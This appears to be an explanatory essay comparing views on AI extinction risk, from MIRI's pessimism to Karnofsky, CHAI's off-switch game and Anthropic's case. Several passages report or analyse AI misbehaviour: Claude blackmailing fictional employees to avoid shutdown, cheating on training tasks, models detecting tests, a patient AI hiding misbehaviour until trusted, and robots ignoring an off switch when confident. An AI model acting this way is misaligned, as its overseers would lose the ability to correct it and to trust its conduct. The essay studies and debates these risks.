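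*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. It compares AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A reader can accept this argument for stopping without believing that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

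Near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone requires very high confidence in every step of the argument. The argument can be divided into four claims: the AI will have goals its developers didn't choose, those goals will be incompatible with human survival, the AI will be able to act on them, and nobody will get a second try. If the claims are independent, someone who is 90% sure of each should be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). To be 90% sure of all four, they would need to be about 97% sure of each.

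MIRI would object that the claims aren't independent and that many paths lead to the same disaster. It compares the possible goals of a superintelligence to lottery tickets, nearly all of which lose. The comparison is fair if training has little influence on which goals a superintelligence ends up with. Most of MIRI's critics within AI safety think training could strongly influence those goals by the time anyone builds one.

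### What the authors are sure of and what they leave open

The book distinguishes "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". Predicting tomorrow's winning lottery numbers is a hard call, but predicting that a particular ticket will lose is an easy one. Yudkowsky and Soares regard extinction from superintelligence built with present methods as an easy call. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Lincoln Quirk singles out the passage on hard and easy calls as one of the book's best.

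They think most other questions are hard to answer. They don't claim to know what goals a superintelligence would have or how it would kill people, and they compare humanity's position to that of the Aztecs when they first faced guns. They also don't know when superintelligence will arrive. MIRI would be "uncomfortable" ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. When the institute polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher forecasting 52 years, according to MIRI (2024).

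They also think the problem can be solved and the technology has value. Bourgon told the senators that AI systems at the time posed no existential threat, and that researchers would eventually solve alignment given enough time, perhaps several generations. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

The strength of the claim varies with the audience. The book's thesis allows no exceptions, while *The Problem* leaves up to a 10% chance of survival even if governments do little. MIRI (2026) wrote in May that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe", which someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 60% could sincerely say. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has considered MIRI for grants, finds the institute cagey about its probability and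 guesses that it is around 95–99%.

MIRI's staff agree that the danger is grave but differ over what could still help. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather people enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to their smarter successors. The 2024 update says that others at the institute have different levels of hope about technical work. Lisa Thiergart dissented in the same document because she wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research, and she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation over the next one to three years. In the comments, someone replying on MIRI's behalf said that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares. MIRI also runs a series of essays, with a statement at the top that the writers don't claim to speak for the whole institute.

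### From research to public warning

For most of its history, MIRI tried to solve the problem itself. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". By late 2021, Yudkowsky saw no way out through hard work alone.

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Jakub Kraus, 2025) calls the post only "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky's argument was serious. He thought it was obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". He used "dignity" to mean improving the odds of survival, even if they stayed very poor. Later that year he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect attempts at alignment to fail.

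MIRI's leaders became slightly more hopeful in 2023, for political reasons. ChatGPT had made AI a subject of ordinary conversation, and people outside the field took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. At the Senate forum Bourgon attended, majority leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone for their p(doom). That autumn MIRI (2023) announced that technical research was no longer its top priority.

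In its 2024 update, MIRI said it was "very unlikely" that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent extinction, so its new plan was to persuade governments to agree on a halt. It thought this was also very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) named policymakers as its main audience and said it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians treat as respectable. In the meantime, it asked governments and AI companies to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to shut down development if they later decided to.

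Not all of MIRI's sympathisers thought it should give up on research. One reader of the update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader thought alignment might look hopeless for a reason similar to why physicists spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. Another worried that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment then appeared to progress, even if the progress wasn't real. MIRI replied that it had arguments besides the difficulty of alignment, and that it would keep saying what it believed.

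The book took the campaign to a much wider public. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international authority to monitor any group of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and for a ban on publishing research into more efficient AI techniques. Governments would enforce the rules by treaty and, as a last resort, by military strikes on data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have since drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is meant to halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

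MIRI (2025) reported that by the end of 2025, members of Congress had told it that the book influenced their thinking, but that it remained to be seen whether they would act. Bourgon had also testified to the Canadian House of Commons.

In 2026, MIRI has mostly campaigned, though it still does a small amount of alignment research. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, in the hope that readers drawn by the other subjects will become interested in extinction too. MIRI also called for a global halt in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, and its governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and more than a thousand AI company employees joined calls for a possible slowdown, MIRI declared that the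 global conversation on AI had begun.

### Objections from people who also fear AI

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts much of their argument but not the title of their book. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he argues that nobody is about to do that, and that by the time superintelligence arrives, researchers may have had years of practice with powerful AI, including systems that misbehave in obvious and damaging ways. To justify the title's unqualified claim, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that none of those differences would matter, and Shlegeris says they barely try to do so in the book.

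He thinks this is a gap in the argument itself, not just its presentation, because he expects safety work to pay off in the intervening years. When someone asked whether three years of working with near-human AI would change the conclusion of *The Problem*, a LessWrong reader answered that it would make the likelihood of takeover much more complicated to judge. That seems right. Three years might be too few, but showing that would require explaining what researchers would try in that time and why each attempt would fail.

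In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier traces the problem to an assumption she says the book hardly mentions. MIRI's early writing assumed that an AI would improve itself so quickly that it would go from below human ability to far above it almost at once. If that happens, developers get only one try. But Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and AI systems have spent years in that range.

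Yudkowsky replies that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. He has a point, because even if AI improves gradually, there must be a first system that could take over if it tried, and every earlier success will have been with systems that couldn't. But gradual progress would make that system more like the one before it, which researchers would have studied and might have learned to fix. Without a sudden jump, the case for a large risk still holds, but a risk above 90% is much harder to justify.

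Collier also complains that nothing seems to change the authors' minds. In 2006, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand, and he concluded that its values would be alien. Now that companies train AI systems on human writing, he reaches the same conclusion. Collier thinks the human writing should make some difference to that conclusion. When chatbots have harmed people, it has often been by flattering them, as people do to keep customers. She made this argument before the rogue AI incidents of 2026, which MIRI now cites in its appeals. Those incidents weaken any claim that existing methods control AI behaviour, but they don't show that its motives are alien.

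Transformer questions why an AI with strange goals would exterminate humanity, since humans have kept monkeys around. A reader replied that more than half of primate species are endangered because people wanted their forests for timber and farmland. This is a good reply to anyone who expects an indifferent superintelligence to spare humanity by default. It is weaker against Greenblatt's view that AIs might care about humans slightly, because even slight concern has led people to protect some monkeys.

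Alexander puts his own p(doom) below 25%, yet he recommends the book and calls it impressive. He dislikes its central story, in which an AI called Sable becomes dangerous during a 16-hour test because of a fictional technique for using more chips at once. The technique produces the sudden jump that moderates doubt, and he thinks the authors should have argued for such a jump if they consider it likely. He considers the treaty proportionate given their assumptions, and notes that it closely follows existing arms control. He is less impressed by their plan for getting one, which amounts to asking leaders to signal that they are open to a treaty and everyone else to engage in ordinary politics.

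William MacAskill disagrees more about what people should do. He calls the risk of AI takeover high but not extremely high (for example, 1–40%), and has put his own estimate at 1–10%. At those odds, he would rather try dozens of measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI development at the most dangerous stage, than rely entirely on a ban that may never come. He recalls failing to interest a donor who took AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic funding for AI safety, because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI and considered that a dumb idea.

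One effective altruist replied that MacAskill had the burden of proof backwards, because if a mistake would kill everyone, the people who want to continue developing AI should have to show that their safety measures are enough. This is a strong argument for caution, but it doesn't show that the measures will fail. MacAskill accepts part of the argument, since he wants governments to have the option of slowing down.

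MacAskill seems to agree with MIRI that AI companies are behaving irresponsibly and that governments should monitor large collections of chips. In an exchange with Shlegeris, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that agreement on such points was overwhelmingly more important to MIRI than whether the risk is 20–50% or far higher. Shlegeris replied that the authors had chosen to make the stronger claim central to the book, so reviewers were entitled to respond to it. He is right about the book, though Bensinger's comment is a useful guide to what MIRI would settle for.

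### The Harvard audience

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey measuring how well Soares's case persuaded the audience at a public talk he gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing would be easier to align. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

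About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceeded "largely unimpeded". The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

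| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining respondent had heard nothing about the subject before.)

Newcomers changed their views most, as one might expect of people hearing an argument for the first time. The decline among experts comes from only two people, so it is weak evidence that experts found flaws in the talk. Many of them had presumably already heard Soares's arguments and taken them into account.

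Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% before the talk to 96% after it. The audience was not typical, since its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, and that people may have felt pressure to give higher numbers just after hearing the case for them. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to see whether the change lasted. Soares was also the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring. The study shows that an hour with him can raise a willing listener's estimate, at least for the evening, but not whether the new estimate is more accurate.

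### Pessimists outside MIRI

Some people outside MIRI reach similar conclusions. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity above 99%, which is higher than MIRI's published figure. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, argued alongside Soares for a global halt in the podcast episode *The AI Doomers* (2025). Some effective altruists also agree. One who responded to MacAskill called a pause "our only shot" at surviving more than a few years.

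More people have begun to say openly that AI might kill everyone, particularly since Coxon's resignation, which the newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade* says greatly accelerated a trend already under way. Saying this, or supporting Yudkowsky's preferred policy, falls well short of his claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. At a public debate in 2026, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson said he supported a treaty banning superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders has called for countries to cooperate on AI as they did on nuclear weapons. MIRI reported both as encouraging news.

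## CHAI, funders and researchers who see a large risk that can be reduced

Many people who fund or do AI safety work think AI could well cause a catastrophe, but that the right work would make one less likely. Holden Karnofsky, who declined to recommend MIRI in 2012 and later funded it, has explained this view in detail. Stuart Russell of CHAI reached a similar view through a theory of what goes wrong when machines pursue fixed goals.

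### Karnofsky's odds

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in July 2025, "We'll probably get a happy ending even if we do a horrible job." He added that people are doing a horrible job and taking far more risk with AI than they accept in any other area. He thinks this is irresponsible, which he distinguishes from thinking that humanity is doomed.

Some commentators credit Karnofsky with a P(doom) of 50%, but the number does not seem to come from a forecast of doom. One writer who listed it in 2023 noted that he had been answering a "somewhat related question". According to the summary of the 2025 interview, he puts the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 if humanity stays reckless, but in the conversation he said "probably" and gave no figure. He did give 50/50 odds that automated AI research would lead to a "godlike" intelligence within a year.

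His 2023 essay *Success without dignity*, a reply to Yudkowsky's "death with dignity", puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the AI safety community stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. He calls danger "likely by default - but not assured". By 2025 he had become more hopeful about the technology, though more disappointed in how governments and companies were responding to it.

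Karnofsky explains his disagreement with MIRI using a "logistic success curve", an S-shaped graph of the chance of success against how well people handle the problem. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Suppose a safety measure multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. A 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, would rise to 60%, but a 1% chance would rise to only about 1.5%. Someone who shares MIRI's low estimate therefore has good reason to hold out for something drastic. Karnofsky thinks humanity is near the middle of the curve, where modest improvements are very valuable.

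### How a badly handled transition could go well

He divides the future into two phases. In the first, AI systems roughly match human abilities without greatly exceeding them. In the second, they are superintelligent. If people can get honest work out of the first-phase systems for even a few months, they could complete thousands or millions of person-years of research into alignment, ways to catch dangerous AI, and technology for enforcing agreements between rivals before the second phase begins.

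The plan fails if the first-phase AI systems are trying to take over. Karnofsky thinks they may not be, because an AI can be misaligned without wanting power. He compares such an AI to a career software engineer at a company, who may have learned to cheat a little and play office politics but probably hasn't learned to want to rule the world.

He also uses MIRI's comparison with evolution against its argument. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for what they achieved over a lifetime, by any means, so someone could spend 30 years gathering power and still benefit. AI companies mostly train their models on short tasks with results they can check. A model may learn to fake a passing test, but it gets little practice at deceiving people for years to gain money and influence.

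Karnofsky acknowledges that this could go wrong, because companies will probably want AI that can carry out open-ended instructions such as "make me money", and rewarding whatever works would teach the habits he fears. He once assumed that companies would have to train AI this way to make it powerful, but now thinks they might not need to. He also said in July 2025 that researchers had looked for ambitious, resource-seeking AI and mostly failed to find it. The rogue AI incidents of 2026 make that observation less reassuring.

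He raises another problem that seems harder. A patient AI's best strategy might be to behave perfectly and wait while people put it in charge of more and more of the economy. Safety researchers would then have almost no bad behaviour to show anyone. He proposes making takeover very difficult early on by having AI systems monitor one another while researchers examine their internal workings. An AI of roughly human ability might then conclude that rebellion was hopeless. He concedes that a sufficiently superhuman AI could get round these safeguards, so the argument depends on making good use of the period before such systems exist.

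One reader of the essay argued that people who introduce a new technology seldom foresee its effects, citing social media and the food industry, so it is far-fetched to expect a good outcome by luck. Those examples show that harm is common, which Karnofsky accepts, but they are weak evidence about extinction. Another reader pointed to autocrats, who tend to govern worse the longer they hold unchecked power. AI that behaves only as well as humans do might be safe as a colleague but disastrous if it became superintelligent. This objection is stronger, and Karnofsky himself says it is harder to be reassuring about AI that might see people as people see ants.

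### His view of a pause

Karnofsky is hopeful, but he does not want AI companies to press ahead. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote in *We're not ready*, an October 2023 essay. He was less sure about a partial pause. A temporary ban on large training runs, for example, might leave companies free to improve their algorithms and stockpile hardware, and progress after the ban could then be much faster than if there had been no ban. Badly enforced rules could also drive the most worried people out of AI development and leave it to people who are less worried.

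He rejects the common idea that AI companies all want to slow down but are trapped in a race. He thinks many of their leaders either don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. If everyone who shared his fears left the industry, he expects progress would slow only slightly.

He therefore treats a worldwide pause and a pause by one company as separate questions. At Anthropic, he led work on the 2026 revision of the company's safety policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In his post on the revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". His family's stake in Anthropic is a reason to be cautious about his judgement here, and he told 80,000 Hours that listeners were right to take it into account.

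### The fear of a human takeover

Karnofsky thinks the AI safety community has focused a little too much on misaligned AI and too little on people who might use obedient AI to seize power. He guesses that a human takeover is less likely than an AI takeover, though perhaps not by much. He thinks it would probably be worse if it happened, because humans can be vindictive and may enjoy the suffering of people they dislike.

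A coup could happen if a reckless head of state hands the military over to AI before other countries dare to. It could also happen if someone inside an AI company, or a hacker, secretly trains a model to be loyal to them and the model later runs an army. Anyone planning a coup today needs help from many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. A military made up of copies of one loyal AI would remove that obstacle.

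Karnofsky would like AI companies to ensure that nobody, including the chief executive, can train a model without a second person checking the data and the purpose. He would also like models to refuse to help with a coup. It is harder to say whether they should report one, since a model that reports its users will sometimes accuse innocent people. He has no plan that would bring the risk below 1%, but he doesn't think it is anywhere near 50%, partly because most heads of state who gained such power would probably want the world to prosper.

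Someone who shares this fear might think AI is the most important problem in the world mainly because of what a dictator could do with it.

### What funders and careers advisers conclude

Coefficient Giving's reasons for funding AI work, like Karnofsky's, depend on being able to reduce the risk. Its AI programme, Navigating Transformative AI, pays for technical research, policy work and the training of people new to the field. A funder would have little reason to support most of this work if it were certain of disaster, and no reason to support any of it if it thought the risk negligible.

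For years, the weakest part of the case was whether there was any useful work to fund. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) presented a four-part plan from Karnofsky: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a careful AI company, and better information security. By the 2025 interview, he could list 39 projects with clear goals. In one, researchers deliberately train a deceptive model, then test whether their methods can detect the deception. Karnofsky says the advantage of such work is that people can tell whether they have succeeded.

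Karnofsky's model for achieving change comes partly from Open Philanthropy's work on farm animal welfare. When the foundation began funding this work, many advocates were handing out leaflets about veganism or hoping for a legal ban on factory farming. The foundation paid for campaigns that asked companies to buy only cage-free eggs, a fairly cheap concession. Companies agreed quickly, and Karnofsky estimates that perhaps half or more kept their promises. He considers this the foundation's most successful programme and would like AI companies to adopt similarly cheap safety measures.

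The comparison is weak because a hen benefits from leaving her cage even if other hens stay in theirs, whereas one reckless AI company might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky replies that the side with most of the resources usually wins. Criminals, for example, ignore rules that bind the police but don't overthrow civilisation. He expects the leading companies' AI systems, if they are reasonably safe, to help contain the others. His argument is plausible for most kinds of crime but less so for biological weapons, because a small group might use them to do damage that a much larger group couldn't stop. He also thinks that only government policy can reduce the risk to a low level, so company promises would be a partial remedy even if they worked.

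80,000 Hours presents the risk of AI takeover in five claims: people will probably build advanced AI with long-term goals, such systems may be inclined to seek power, they could succeed in disempowering humanity, people might create them without enough safeguards despite knowing the danger, and work on the problem is neglected and tractable. Only the first is presented as probable, and the next three as possible. A reader can accept all five and still expect things to turn out well, whereas MIRI's case depends on a much stronger version of each. 80,000 Hours has also covered human power grabs, in a separate interview with the researcher Tom Davidson about AI-enabled coups.

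Smaller funders have moved in the same direction. EA Funds, which makes grants with donations from effective altruists, has replaced its Long-Term Future Fund, which had a broader purpose, with one devoted to AI. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, mainly for reducing the risk of a global catastrophe.

### CHAI's place at Berkeley

Russell founded CHAI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. He was already one of the best-known AI researchers, having written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. Open Philanthropy provided most of the launch money, with additional grants from the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The founding group included professors from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan.

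Although its main funder is closely associated with effective altruism, CHAI is an academic research centre. Its professors hold university posts, supervise doctoral students and publish at ordinary computer science conferences. They don't compare AI with malaria or factory farming to decide where money should go, and researchers don't have to accept effective altruism to join. Russell's concern about advanced AI also predates the movement. In the first edition of his textbook, published in 1995, he raised the question of what would happen if AI researchers succeeded.

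A measure of the influence of effective altruist money would therefore include CHAI, but a measure of what effective altruists believe should leave it out unless individual members say they belong to the movement.

### Russell's case against fixed objectives

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that AI research has been using a mistaken definition of success. Under what he calls the standard model, people give a machine an objective, and the machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve it. This is harmless while machines are weak, because people can correct a badly chosen objective when they see the results. A more capable machine will pursue the same objective more effectively and have more ways to stop people from correcting it.

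Russell compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his daughter. When people ask for something, they leave out many other things they care about, and a machine designed only to fulfil the request will sacrifice all of them for a slightly better result. A machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible might give millions of people tumours so that it could run more trials at once.

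Russell argues that a machine doesn't need an instinct for survival to resist being turned off. In his example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is dead, so it has to stay on to do the task. MIRI makes the same argument, but Russell thinks the problem comes from giving the machine a fixed objective, and that engineers could stop doing so.

He proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. He and his colleagues call the resulting problem an assistance game, in which the human and the machine both pursue what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is.

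Russell's proposal is hard to apply to present systems mainly because developers can't reliably give a large language model any chosen objective, a problem known as inner alignment. In reply, Russell argues that a system trained to imitate human writing may absorb human goals, such as the desire for money or power, and pursue them on its own behalf. This gives him another reason to worry about current methods, but it doesn't solve the problem, and his alternative would have to replace or substantially change those methods.

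His public statements have become blunter as AI has improved. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and in October 2025 he supported a call from the Future of Life Institute to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. He described the call as simply a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. He has also accused governments of letting companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. He could hold these positions without accepting MIRI's odds, since a much smaller risk would justify the same demand.

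### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell tested the central idea mathematically by asking whether a machine could have its own reason to let people switch it off.

A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a rough idea of it. The robot can take the action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human lets it continue when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative.

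The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, so it compares the expected values of its options. Acting is worth E[*U*], the probability-weighted average of the possible values. Switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], because the human keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. Since max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, waiting never has a lower expected value than acting or switching off.

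Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch off: 0
- Wait for the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better than acting by 4 points, exactly the expected harm that the human's veto prevents. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the human has information it lacks.

This depends on the robot being uncertain and the human being reliable. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, waiting gains it only 0.1. If the human also makes mistakes, waiting can be worse than acting. The table shows the value of each choice at different levels of confidence, including one case where the human decides wrongly 5% of the time.

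| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act | Wait, perfect human | Wait, human wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the robot is 99% confident that its action is good, it does better by ignoring a slightly unreliable human. In this example, it should wait for the human only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own estimate of the chance that the action is bad. An AI that had studied people for long enough might decide that it understood their interests better than they did and stop asking them.

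The 2016 paper itself showed that the incentive weakens in these ways, and CHAI researchers have two main answers. The first is that a robot that knows better should sometimes disobey, since few people would want a self-driving car to obey a toddler. The second is that designers should keep the robot's uncertainty broad enough that it doesn't become confident too soon. Human preferences are complicated, change over time, and differ between people, so a well-designed machine should still have more to learn for a very long time.

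The first answer is right if the robot's confidence is justified. But Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), showed that a robot whose designers gave it a mistaken model of human preferences may be confidently wrong and refuse to shut down in just the situation where the off switch matters most. Yudkowsky similarly objects that an AI that has learned all it can from humans no longer has any reason to defer to them, even if it misinterprets what it learned. CHAI's second answer reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because designers can also make mistakes about uncertainty.

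The game therefore weakens one step of MIRI's argument. An AI that plans well and pursues a goal persistently won't necessarily treat the off switch as an obstacle. Whether it does depends on how sure it is about the goal. But the robot in the game is safe only because somebody designed it to be uncertain in the right way, and a company in a hurry might skip this or get it wrong. Someone who takes both points seriously has reason to expect a substantial risk and think research could reduce it.

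CHAI has continued trying to make assistance games work outside simple examples. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The assistant had to infer from what its partner built which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the partner had in mind, and it reduced the number of actions human players needed to finish. But a wrong guess about a Minecraft house does very little harm, and the leading AI companies still build their models in other ways.

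## Anthropic and the view that safety-minded developers should build advanced AI

Anthropic's leaders think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they build it because they expect others to build it anyway. They believe a careful company at the front of the field can make everyone's AI safer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sees a 25% chance of things going very badly. But he rejects MIRI's view that disaster follows almost inevitably from current methods, and much of his worry is about what people might do with AI that obeys them.

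### The case for building it

Anthropic first explained its reasoning at length in "Core Views on AI Safety", published in March 2023. The company described three possibilities. If alignment was easy, existing methods would nearly be enough. If it was hard but solvable, a catastrophe was plausible and research could prevent it. If it was impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn others. The company didn't claim to know which was true, but argued that researchers needed the most capable models to find out, because the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability.

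Amodei has since put more weight on a second reason, his view that developers can change the odds of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls people who thought of building AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Developers' safeguards affect whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, and their training methods affect whether humans keep control of it. If he is right, a P(doom) estimate is partly a forecast of how well companies and governments will behave.

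He calls his plan for improving their behaviour a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. The best public example is probably the safety policy Anthropic published in September 2023, which required stricter precautions as models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months, though governments were also pressing for such policies.

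Amodei admits that Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it leads them, but that leading also speeds up the field. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and that it draws its rivals into both. He thinks that even Anthropic's practices are far too weak for superintelligence, and so don't justify the extra speed. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example. To answer this serious objection, Anthropic has to show that the extra influence it gets from leading is worth the extra speed, and both are hard to measure.

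Anthropic's case for building advanced AI depends largely on whether the field would move almost as fast without it. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Amodei on misalignment and "doomerism"

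In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay on the dangers of AI that he had shared in advance with Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears in about 2027. The country might be misaligned, with hostile aims of its own, but the other dangers he describes don't depend on misalignment. Terrorists might hire its citizens, or a dictator might control it. Even a peaceful country could cause mass unemployment, or change the world so fast that societies became unstable.

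Amodei takes misalignment seriously but is not convinced by the usual argument for expecting it, that an AI will learn to seek power because power helps with almost any task. He replies that the argument depends on an AI pursuing one narrow goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up many humanlike characters, or "personas", from the human writing they learn from, and that later training seems mostly to select among them.

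One commenter in LessWrong's discussion *on the adolescence of technology* replied that pessimists had argued carefully that AI would be single-minded and had not simply assumed it. That correction is fair. Whether or not the argument succeeds, MIRI does argue that an AI must be persistent to finish long, difficult projects. But this argument is about future systems and Amodei's evidence comes from present ones, so neither side can refute the other yet.

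Amodei accepts a more modest form of the pessimists' case. AI systems develop many strange behaviours, and as the systems become more capable, some of these may be persistent and destructive. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humans deserve extinction for what they have done to animals. It might also conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to eliminate the other players.

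Amodei's examples from Anthropic's own laboratory are less exotic. In one test, Claude learned that fictional employees were about to shut it down, and sometimes blackmailed them. In another, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After cheating, Claude seemed to decide that it was a bad person and began to misbehave in other ways. Researchers solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them find faults in the tasks. Few people would have predicted either the problem or the solution. Amodei also warns that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

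He concludes that misalignment is a real risk but disagrees that it is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He thinks the odds of overcoming it are good if people act decisively and carefully. He wants to improve those odds through better training, tools for examining what happens inside a model, public reports of bad behaviour, and laws that bind every leading company.

Amodei uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He says some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 made a political backlash certain by demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses him of trying to look like the sensible middle while attacking anyone who speaks too plainly. The first part of Amodei's definition doesn't fit MIRI, whose leaders think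 a treaty could prevent extinction. The second part is mostly a complaint about tone, and the people he criticizes may still be right about the risk.

### What the 25% covers

In spring 2026, Rob Bensinger of MIRI accused effective altruists of playing down the danger of AI. He wrote on X that too many of them spin their statements for effect instead of just saying what they think. He aimed much of this at "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people". In his account, they refuse to discuss dangers that nobody has observed yet, and they assume that alignment is solvable and an international agreement is impossible until someone proves otherwise.

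Scott Alexander replied that Karnofsky and Amodei state their fears openly. Karnofsky had called the situation terrifying. Amodei had published his 25% estimate and said he wished there were five to ten more years before AGI. Alexander wrote that neither says every plan except a pause is hopeless, because neither believes it.

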